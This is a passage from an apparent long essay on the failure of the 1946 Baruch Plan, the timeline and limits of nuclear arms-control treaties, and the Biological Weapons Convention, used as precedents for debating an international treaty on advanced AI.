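The American and Soviet governments could each have doubts about the plan without being sure that the other would cheat. Each only had to consider what position it would be in if the other abandoned the plan partway through.

Under Baruch's proposed sequence, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits, and with them a good deal about its atomic programme, while the United States kept its bombs and made more. If the United States then abandoned the plan, it would have learned where the deposits were and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this objection in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its raw materials, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a hidden American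 veto.

The map was worth more than Wallace suggested. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot publicly proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic sites unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe write that one reason no attack came is that American planners did not know where to aim. An honest survey would have given them some of that information.

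Gromyko's proposed sequence would have put the United States in a similar position. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before any working system could show whether Soviet laboratories had stopped their weapons work. American forces in Europe were shrinking fast after the war, and military planners saw the bomb as their main answer to a much larger Soviet army. If Moscow broke the agreement, the United States would have had to face that army without the bomb while it rebuilt its arsenal.

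The two sides would have found it hard to match each other's concessions step by step, because the United States would still know how to build bombs after giving them up, while the Soviet Union could not hide its mines again after revealing them. The consultants told their American readers that the main plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave it well placed to make weapons. Their criteria for any acceptable plan also included that the United States should be relatively secure compared with any other nation if the plan failed, an assurance that two rivals cannot both have.

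A frank exchange of information would have revealed an American secret, the small size of the country's nuclear arsenal. At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, although a war plan from that January assumed 196. The consultants were less worried about revealing theory, which they thought might save a rival about a year, or possibly no time at all.

Zaidi and Dafoe see a more general obstacle to arms control in the plan's failure. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what its leaders regarded as a mortal threat, and inspections the Soviets could accept would have left the Americans unsure whether they were complying. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that avoided both problems. The consultants' design came closest, since it asked inspectors to look for a few forbidden activities instead of judging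 everything they saw, but even its inspectors would have needed access to the whole country.

### Four explanations

Historians have blamed Stalin, Baruch, secrecy and American bad faith. These explanations are often run together, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by August 1945. He seems not to have feared either the weapon or an arms race, expected to catch up or to compensate with a larger army, and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Even his account therefore describes a stand-off more than a simple Soviet refusal. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an online collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign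 minister Molotov paid close attention to their position at the UN but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Much less evidence has come from Moscow than from Washington, but most of it points the same way.

Baruch's additions seem to have mattered less than their reputation suggests. The quarrel over the veto took up much of the negotiation, yet Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it beside the point. They reasoned that if a country broke an atomic treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by declaring war, whatever the Security Council's rules. Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which made it hard for him to drop. But the first detailed attack on his plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, concentrated on the order of the steps, objecting that the United States would go on making bombs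 throughout most of the process. That objection applied to earlier American proposals too. Gromyko's plan also left mines and reactors in national hands, so Moscow was rejecting the consultants' central idea along with Baruch's changes. Baruch probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the original version would have been unlikely to succeed.

Secrecy mattered mainly because it distorted what the Americans thought they were giving up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually told people that the Soviet Union needed 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. His confidence came partly from a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he claimed already covered 97 per cent of output in December 1945. Because the effort was secret, outsiders could not dispute his estimate, and secrecy rules silenced insiders such as Bush and Conant, who thought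 the Soviet Union could find enough good ore. A government that expects to keep its monopoly for 20 years has little reason to trade it away. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 then reduced public support for international control and made even some scientists more cautious. This helps to explain why the American offer was so guarded, but not why Stalin turned it down.

There is good evidence that the United States was insincere, at least from the middle of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by then the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. One historian thinks Baruch designed the whole plan as propaganda. Yet the consultants believed in their scheme, and some who came round to international control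 did so for practical reasons. Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, and he accepted a cooperative plan in late 1945 after finding that it didn't. Much of the later cynicism came from quarrels over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe, so it was partly a result of the mistrust that was wrecking the talks. The Soviets were cynical too. Historians believe they never expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's plan and proposed it partly for show.

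Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have brought success in 1946. They think a much larger change might have, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, rough military equality, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

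### How the idea got as far as it did

Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that a plan this radical became American policy. Nobody seriously proposed international ownership of any other weapon of the 1940s, and even the UN Charter created nothing so intrusive. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's adoption partly to the shock of the bomb and partly to a terrible war that had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* (2026), which compares that moment with recent warnings about AI, notes that the magazine's editor called for international control of the bomb within days of Hiroshima. *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller in 1946.

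The coalition behind international control was broad but not very solid. Some members were idealists, while others, including Baruch, supported control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, or hoped Moscow would be blamed for failed talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think such hard-headed supporters may be essential because they hold powerful positions, but they are also the first to leave. Even sincere supporters could change their opinions quickly. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its government in exchange for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped the condition and was urging a direct agreement with Moscow. He was about to retire, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest approaching departing officials with ambitious proposals, since they can pursue a legacy at little risk to themselves.

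The scientists were indispensable but easily pushed aside. They estimated how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb far better than Groves did, and nobody else on Acheson's team could have explained what a reactor was for. But Oppenheimer made a bad impression on Truman, who later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. Scientists also had to spend much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home, which left them little time to examine the international plan. When Truman gave the negotiations to Baruch, and Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about the subject, the scientists had no effective response.

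Public opinion was also a weak support, because politicians could find backing in it for almost any policy. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

### Could any terms have worked?

The Baruch Plan's failure shows that a shared danger does not by itself bring rivals to an agreement, at least when one of them has a lead. Pessimists about restraining AGI often rely on the stronger claim that no agreement is possible between a leader and a country trying to catch up. The history supports this claim much less well.

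Nobody offered Stalin the terms most likely to tempt him. The United States could, for example, have proposed to stop making bombs during the survey, which would have met *Pravda*'s complaint. He would probably have refused that too. But the evidence for this mostly concerns Stalin's own plans and his fear of foreigners in the country, so we can learn little from it about a different leader with a different view of the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the case is a sample of one, in which a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions, without relying too heavily on the final result.

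The record shows that the leaders were not very frightened of an atomic arms race. Scientists and much of the public thought one might destroy civilisation, but Stalin did not behave as if he agreed, and most American policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected to be winning throughout. Carlsmith's example of two countries, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does, assumes that both governments see a high risk in building. In 1946 neither did, so the Baruch Plan did not test what happens when both do.

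This is only partly good news for advocates of restraint. Leaders who believed that AGI endangered its own builders would have a reason to hold back that Stalin and Truman lacked. But Stalin and Truman knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and Groves told a public hearing in 1945 that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the accident risks of AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched. If leaders who knew about Hiroshima could still tolerate an arms race, it may be optimistic to expect warnings about AI accidents to persuade leaders to hold back.

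The bargaining problem could also return, with one country giving up its lead in AI while the other opened its data centres. Its severity would depend on the size and value of the lead. Zaidi and Dafoe think rough equality would have made a fair exchange easier to find in 1946, and a lead of a few months in AI is much closer to equality than a monopoly on the bomb. But they also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas the strategic value of AI has no obvious ceiling. Shulman and Armstrong also point out that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

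The consultants' central idea transfers fairly well to AI. If only an international body could train AI systems above a certain size, inspectors would need to find any other large training run, but would not have to judge its purpose. However, international ownership would disrupt far more of the economy than it would have in 1946, because uranium had few other uses then, while businesses everywhere already use AI and the chips that run it. The fate of denatured fuel is also a warning that a treaty relying on a technical method to separate safe AI systems from dangerous ones could fail if the method did.

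Private companies are another complication. Governments owned the bomb programmes in the 1940s, so an agreement between two of them could in principle have been enough. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that the heads of a few AI companies now make decisions that may eventually harm millions of people, and that releasing a powerful system to the public has no nuclear equivalent. She also shows that the nuclear comparison is just as useful to people who want to race. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

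### The campaign for a "Baruch Plan for AI"

Some campaigners take encouragement from the same history because the leading power officially proposed placing its most powerful weapon under international control, and ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the plan. This counts against the view that no government would consider such a step. Zaidi and Dafoe call the episode a rare moment when influential people in the country with the nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

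Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and entrepreneur, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in July 2024. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* called for a new intergovernmental body to manage the risks and opportunities of AI, inspired by the 1946 proposal to control dangerous research, arsenals, facilities and supply chains. The coalition is small, reporting ten member organisations, more than 40 advisers and about $70,000 raised in total.

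Its strategy is to persuade about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump, including Vice-President JD Vance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Trump and President Xi Jinping of China would then lead a treaty together. Part of the pitch is that Trump, who was born the day Baruch presented his plan, could finish what Truman started. Guerreschi wants a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence and serious misuse, and he acknowledges the fear that a badly designed one could turn into a global dictatorship.

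He also lists well-known people outside the coalition who have spoken favourably of the 1946 model, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2024 Bengio called the plan "an important avenue to explore". That wording is modest, and interest in a precedent does not commit anyone to a particular treaty.

The campaigners are right that the plan shows what a leading power may propose, but it is much weaker evidence of what one will give up. Baruch's order of steps let the United States keep its bombs until the end, and the officials with the power to carry out the promise were the least attached to it. Because of Soviet opposition, Congress never had to decide whether to approve the handover.

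Guerreschi attributes the failure at least partly to how governments tried to make the treaty, and says a better method could succeed. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a better method would not have saved the original plan. It could still help today if the deeper obstacles are smaller, and some may be. Writing in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other than they did in 1946 and had less sharply opposed interests.

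The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI relies heavily on Xi's repeated calls for global governance of AI, and its fundraising material describes Trump as the bottleneck. The Soviet example suggests some caution about such calls, because in June 1946 Gromyko publicly proposed a complete ban on atomic weapons while Soviet scientists were trying to build a bomb. A government's willingness to admit inspectors would be much better evidence of its intentions than its support for control in principle.

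## How long did nuclear treaties take, and how much did they limit?

The Baruch Plan talks collapsed at the end of 1946, and governments took another 13 years to sign the first treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of any part of the world. People who expect an AGI treaty to come too late count from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. The first limit on testing came 18 years after that test, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after.

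### The timeline

In the table below, strategic weapons are those that can reach the other superpower's homeland. "National technical means" is the diplomats' term for each side's own satellites, radar and other instruments.

| Treaty | Signed | Years since the first bomb | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | December 1959 | 14 | No military bases, nuclear explosions or radioactive waste in Antarctica | Any of the main parties could inspect any site at any time |
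| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Each country's own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | July 1968 | 23 | No nuclear weapons for countries that had not tested one before 1967 | IAEA inspectors check civilian nuclear material |
| SALT I interim agreement | May 1972 | 27 | Froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers for five years | National technical means |
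| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | May 1972 | 27 | Two missile-defence sites each, later cut to one | National technical means |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | 42 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections and national technical means |
| START I | July 1991 | 46 | 6,000 strategic warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, data exchanges and national technical means |
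| New START | April 2010 | 65 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Inspections, data exchanges and national technical means |

Most of these treaties took effect within two years of signature. START I took more than three, because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it.

Governments found it easiest to ban nuclear weapons from places where they had none. No country kept nuclear weapons in Antarctica, and in the 1959 Antarctic Treaty the Soviet Union agreed that every station there could be inspected, although it refused foreign inspectors at home. It did not open its own missile bases to routine inspection until the INF Treaty, 28 years later.

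The 1963 test ban restricted something the superpowers were already doing, but it covered only the tests that other countries could detect from outside. Negotiators in Geneva had wanted to ban all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans asked to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets were offering three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty left out underground tests. The signatories moved their tests underground, while France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Countries have carried out far more nuclear tests since 1963 than they did before.

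SALT I had a similar gap. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so the agreement limited launchers. Both sides then fitted missiles with several warheads each.

### Warheads before and after the treaties

Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that countries had built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, 97 per cent of them American, Soviet or Russian. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP India, gives yearly totals for the early Cold War. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives figures for the peak and the present. All these figures are estimates, because most governments keep the numbers secret.

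| Year | Warheads in the world | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 16,553 | Antarctic Treaty | CNDP India |
| 1963 | 33,977 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | CNDP India |
| 1968 | 38,974 | NPT opens for signature | CNDP India |
| 1972 | 42,810 | SALT I and ABM Treaty | CNDP India |
| 1986 | about 70,300 | Highest total | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2013 | more than 17,000 | New START in force | Kristensen and Norris |
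| 2026 | about 12,187 | New START expires | Kristensen and colleagues |

*Cold War to Code War* (2024), a post by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, credits the SALT talks with helping to slow the arms race. That slowing is hard to see in the number of warheads worldwide, which was 64 per cent higher in 1986 than in 1972. The superpowers might have built even more without SALT, but nobody can measure that.

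The number of nuclear warheads has since fallen by 83 per cent, and government officials often credit arms control agreements. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended. Some of it happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later, and neither side inspected the other's cuts. Kristensen and Norris add that arms control agreements have traditionally ignored short-range weapons and stored warheads, and have not required anyone to destroy a warhead. The treaties did cap the missiles and bombers that could be used to start a war within minutes, and they let each side know roughly what the other had, but they deserve less credit for the size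 of the fall.

The number of nuclear warheads available for military use has recently been rising. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago.

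### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia had stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the numerical limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The US State Department later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The limit more or less held for almost six years without inspections, but American officials could no longer be sure that it had.

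In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally replied. His administration wanted a new treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and deal with China's growing arsenal. China declined to take part and said the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first. A few days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

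The United States and Russia have had no legally binding limits on their strategic forces since New START expired. *After New START* (2026) describes this as the first such gap since the early 1970s, but strictly there was an earlier one, from October 1977, when the SALT I interim agreement ran out, to December 1994, when START I came into force. SALT II never took effect. For about nine years of that gap, both governments broadly kept to the SALT limits anyway. Russia's 2025 offer to keep to the New START limits therefore had a precedent, although in the earlier case both sides were still negotiating.

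On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the outcome "woefully insufficient" and notes that the same three powers, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

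More than 81 years after the first atomic bomb, no treaty caps the arsenal of any nuclear-armed state. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years before the United States left it in 2002, and the INF Treaty lasted 31. How long treaties last matters to anyone who wants to halt AI development until alignment is solved, since nobody knows how long that would take.

### What made agreement possible

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and their governments signed the test ban less than ten months later. But diplomats had been discussing a ban in Geneva since 1958, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a version that left out underground tests. The crisis gave leaders a reason to accept an existing proposal. Without those years of apparently fruitless talks, the fear might have passed before a treaty was ready to sign.

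Small gestures also helped. In June 1963 Kennedy said in a speech that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. He asked for nothing in return, and the final talks opened in Moscow the following month. Psychologists call this approach graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side makes a modest concession and waits to see whether the other responds. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara 2024), a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, suggests that the great powers could try it with AI safety. The approach suits concessions that do a country little harm if the other side doesn't respond. A government that thinks a lead of a few months in AI could decide everything would find it hard to make the first gesture.

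Satellites made SALT possible. American spy satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, and Soviet satellites were photographing the United States by 1962. By 1972 each side could count the other's launchers from orbit, which avoided the Soviet objection to inspectors that had helped to defeat earlier proposals. Without satellites, the two governments could not have reached an agreement like SALT in 1950, however willing they were. SALT I and the ABM Treaty banned interference with these satellites.

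Rough equality mattered too, though perhaps less than people assume. In 1963 the United States had 29,459 warheads to the Soviet Union's 4,238, about seven times as many, yet the two agreed on a test ban. They agreed to freeze missile numbers in 1972, when the United States had about twice as many warheads and the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles. A country that is far behind can accept a limit on tests more easily than a limit on weapons, which would keep it behind. American leaders had little reason to freeze missile numbers while they expected to stay well ahead.

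The ABM Treaty also saved money. A nationwide missile defence was extremely expensive, and the other side could overwhelm it more cheaply by building extra missiles, so both sides lost little by giving it up. A similar bargain over AI would be harder, because developers expect to earn money from the systems they would have to stop building.

### What non-proliferation achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Four countries had the bomb at the time. Nine have it today, 63 years later: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

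The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the best evidence that governments can hold back a dangerous technology, but comparing it with Kennedy's number exaggerates their success. He was warning about what could happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and he was arguing for a test ban. A more cautious comparison starts in 1968. Five countries had tested a bomb by then, and historians generally believe that Israel had built one without announcing it. In the 58 years since, four more countries have built nuclear weapons, or about one every 15 years. They are India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later gave its weapons up.

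India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty, left it and built the bomb. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared sites but did not discover the full extent of the programme until after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then designed stricter inspections, which countries can accept under an additional agreement dating from 1997.

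By most counts, about 30 countries have at least explored building nuclear weapons, and most of them stopped. Their reasons differed, and only some involved the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

- **Sweden** did serious design work in the 1950s and 1960s, then gave up the option and signed the NPT in 1968. Cost, domestic opposition and confidence that the United States would help in a war all played a part.
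- **South Korea and Taiwan** stopped in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy American pressure. Both depended on the United States for their defence.
- **Argentina and Brazil** were rivals with suspicious nuclear programmes. After both countries returned to civilian government they set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites.
- **South Africa** built six bombs in secret and dismantled them as white minority rule came to an end. McNiesh (2013), in *The History of Global Nuclear Stockpiles*, notes that the government did not admit to the programme until 1993, when the weapons were already gone.
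- **Libya** gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and agreed to send them to Russia. Ukraine was the last to agree, in 1994. The three countries are a separate case because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes for the warheads they gave up.

The NPT made it easier for countries to forgo nuclear weapons. It gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same, and it made each decision a public promise that others could hold the country to. But alliances and threats probably did as much. A country protected by an American security guarantee loses little by going without its own bomb, and no outside power could offer the United States or China such a guarantee in exchange for giving up superintelligence. Countries that resisted limits on their nuclear programmes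 have sometimes been attacked instead. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, an NPT member.

### Would 18 years be too long?

Published forecasts for AGI currently range from before 2030 to around 2050. If a treaty on AI takes as long as the test ban or the NPT did, whether it arrives before AGI depends largely on when that period starts.

| Starting point for AI | Treaty after 18 years | Treaty after 23 years |
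|---|---|---|
| 2000: Bill Joy's public warning | 2018 | 2023 |
| 2012: neural networks trained on graphics chips win a leading image-recognition contest | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT | 2040 | 2045 |
| 2030: the first AGI, on a short forecast | 2048 | 2053 |

If an AI treaty takes as long as the nuclear treaties did and AGI arrives in 2030, the treaty would come in time only if we count from 2012 or earlier, and then just barely. If AGI arrives in 2050, counting from ChatGPT's release leaves five to ten years to spare. Counting from Joy's warning gives dates that have already passed without a treaty, so either his essay was the wrong starting point or governments are slower with AI than they were with nuclear weapons.

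This table can easily mislead because the result depends on the starting point. The nuclear count starts from a working bomb, and the closest match is a working AGI. On that reading, a treaty would come 18 years after the thing it was meant to prevent, however late AGI arrives. Optimists prefer to start from a scientific breakthrough such as the one in 2012, but then the nuclear count should also start from a breakthrough, the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. That makes it about 25 years to the test ban and 30 to the NPT, which moves the AI dates to 2037 and 2042. Both dates would still fall before a 2050 forecast for AGI, but by a smaller margin.

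The choice of treaty matters as much as the choice of starting point. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a halt on developing more capable AI is a ban on all tests, because a country that cannot test finds it hard to develop new designs. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 51 years after the first bomb. It has never taken effect, partly because the United States has not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that took this long would come too late even under the long forecasts for AGI.

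Most of those years, though, passed without serious negotiation. Once diplomats began negotiating a particular treaty, they usually took much less time to finish it.

| Treaty | Talks began | Years of talks before signature |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | 1.5 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | 5 |
| NPT | August 1965 | 3 |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | November 1969 | 2.5 |
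| INF Treaty | November 1981 | 6 |
| START I | June 1982 | 9 |
| New START | Spring 2009 | 1 |

The median negotiation took three years. At that pace, talks on AI that opened in 2027 would finish in 2030, and at the pace of START I they would finish in 2036. The length of the talks is a fairer guide to how fast governments can act, but it still makes them look faster than they were. Each negotiation began when both sides already wanted something from it, and they had often needed the time beforehand to reach that point. In the 1950s and 1960s, the superpowers also had to work out what could be verified, which took technology as well as discussion.

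The 18 years are how long fear, satellites and political interest took to come together in one rivalry, so they are not a minimum time for making a treaty. After the Shenzhen trip, Trump said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. That is much less advanced than the talks that opened in Geneva in 1958, when the nuclear powers were already discussing how many monitoring stations a test ban would need.

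### A low standard of success

If Scher is right that even one misaligned superintelligence would be a disaster, the successes of nuclear non-proliferation are the wrong standard for controls on AGI. Nuclear weapons do no harm until somebody decides to use them, and deterrence gave every government a strong reason not to. Once a misaligned superintelligence is built, people might have no further chance to prevent the harm.

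A rough calculation shows how much stricter that standard is. If *n* governments or companies could each build superintelligence, and each independently holds back with probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold back is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each one holds back | Chance that all hold back, with ten potential builders | Chance that all hold back, with three |
|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 2% | 30% |
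| 95% | 60% | 86% |
| 99% | 90% | 97% |

Roughly two in three countries that explored building the bomb stopped short of it. That counts as a success for non-proliferation, but if each of ten potential builders of superintelligence independently had a two-in-three chance of abstaining, the chance that all ten would abstain is only about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, and countries do not make such decisions independently. A treaty that everyone trusts makes every country more likely to abstain, while one defection can make them all less likely to. Still, the calculation explains why advocates of a halt care so much about keeping the number of capable builders small.

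The absence of nuclear war may be partly due to luck. ControlAI lists several close calls, including a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an attack and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for a missile in 1995. If those incidents could have led to nuclear war, 81 years without one is weaker evidence of the treaties' quality than it seems.

One weakness of the objection is that the NPT recognised five nuclear powers because five countries had already tested the bomb. If countries had agreed on the same rule before anyone had tested one, it would have recognised no nuclear powers. Governments might also have held to a stricter standard if they had needed one. If physicists had found in 1945 that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have gained anything by building a bomb, and the superpowers would have had a strong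 reason to stop each other.

It is unclear whether they would have believed the physicists, or who would have enforced the ban. The United States and the Soviet Union pressured other countries to join the NPT partly because it protected their own dominance. Under a ban with no exceptions, they would have to enforce a rule that also bound them.

### One treaty or many

Another reply is that the high standard is right, but a single treaty does not have to meet it at once. Governments broadly agreed on avoiding nuclear war, and each treaty dealt with the part of the problem they could handle at the time: first Antarctica, then tests in the air, then the spread of weapons, then launchers, then whole classes of missile. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban did not need to know what START I would look like. On this view, people who refuse to discuss a treaty on superintelligence until someone has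 written all its rules are asking for something arms control has never had.

History partly supports this reply. SALT I established satellites as a legitimate way to check compliance with a treaty, and later agreements kept that principle and added inspections. ControlAI concludes that AI agreements could begin with trust-building measures, such as shared technical standards and outside audits, and add stronger commitments later. Partial treaties can also reveal their faults in time to fix them, as the NPT did in Iraq.

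A partial treaty can reduce public pressure for a complete one. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the public worried much less about tests because radioactive fallout had largely stopped, and 33 years passed before governments signed a complete ban. Competition also tends to move into whatever a treaty leaves out, as it did with underground tests and multiple warheads. A cap on the compute used to train AI would have the same effect if developers responded by improving their algorithms. The gaps in nuclear treaties cost money and added to the danger, but the world had time to close some of them.

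A series of AI treaties would have as much time to develop as the nuclear treaties did only if the early ones applied to systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Inspectors who missed a forbidden training run could then learn from the mistake, much as the IAEA learned from missing Iraq's secret nuclear program. If they missed a run after superintelligence had become possible, it might kill everyone before another treaty could be written.

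## What happened under a Biological Weapons Convention without inspections?

The nuclear treaties limited weapons that satellites and inspectors could observe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but gave its members no way to check on one another. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This may be the strongest precedent for people who doubt that governments could ban work on AGI, because a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for war.

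### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return, and no president had given up an entire class of weapons before. The Army had stocks of the agents that cause anthrax, tularaemia, brucellosis and Q fever, and of fungi for killing crops. In 1950 the Navy had secretly sprayed supposedly harmless bacteria over San Francisco. In February 1970 Nixon also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things make.

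Historians explain Nixon's decision in several ways. Some stress public opinion. In 1968 nerve agent drifted out of an Army testing ground in Utah, and about 3,000 sheep died. After NBC broadcast a documentary on these weapons in February 1969, Congressman Richard McCarthy, who had known nothing about them, soon became one of the programme's main critics. Other historians stress foreign opinion. Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, when the United States had still not ratified the 1925 ban on using gas and germs in war. Others credit scientists, above all Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had organised a petition signed by thousands of colleagues, advised the White House, and was a friend of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

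These accounts explain why Nixon ordered a review better than they explain what he decided. A chemical weapon killed the sheep, and another was involved in the July 1969 accident that embarrassed the Army at an American base on Okinawa. If public anger had settled the matter, Nixon would have given up chemical weapons. Instead he kept them, as most of his advisers wanted, and gave up biological weapons, which nearly all of them thought the country could do without. His science advisers had reported that germs were unpredictable and hard to store, and took days to cause disease. The military chiefs wanted to keep them for retaliation, but at the decisive meeting on 18 November only General Earle Wheeler argued for this. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president's view: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

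In the 1960s the US Army released germs over the Pacific, with caged monkeys on barges as targets, and showed that biological weapons could infect animals many kilometres downwind. But a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them, and Meselson argued that American research would mostly teach poorer countries to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up little when Nixon renounced biological weapons, and doing so may even have protected its advantage.

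### What the convention bans, and what it leaves out

Britain's proposal covered biological weapons alone because its diplomats thought a ban on chemical weapons would take much longer. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both together until March 1971. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

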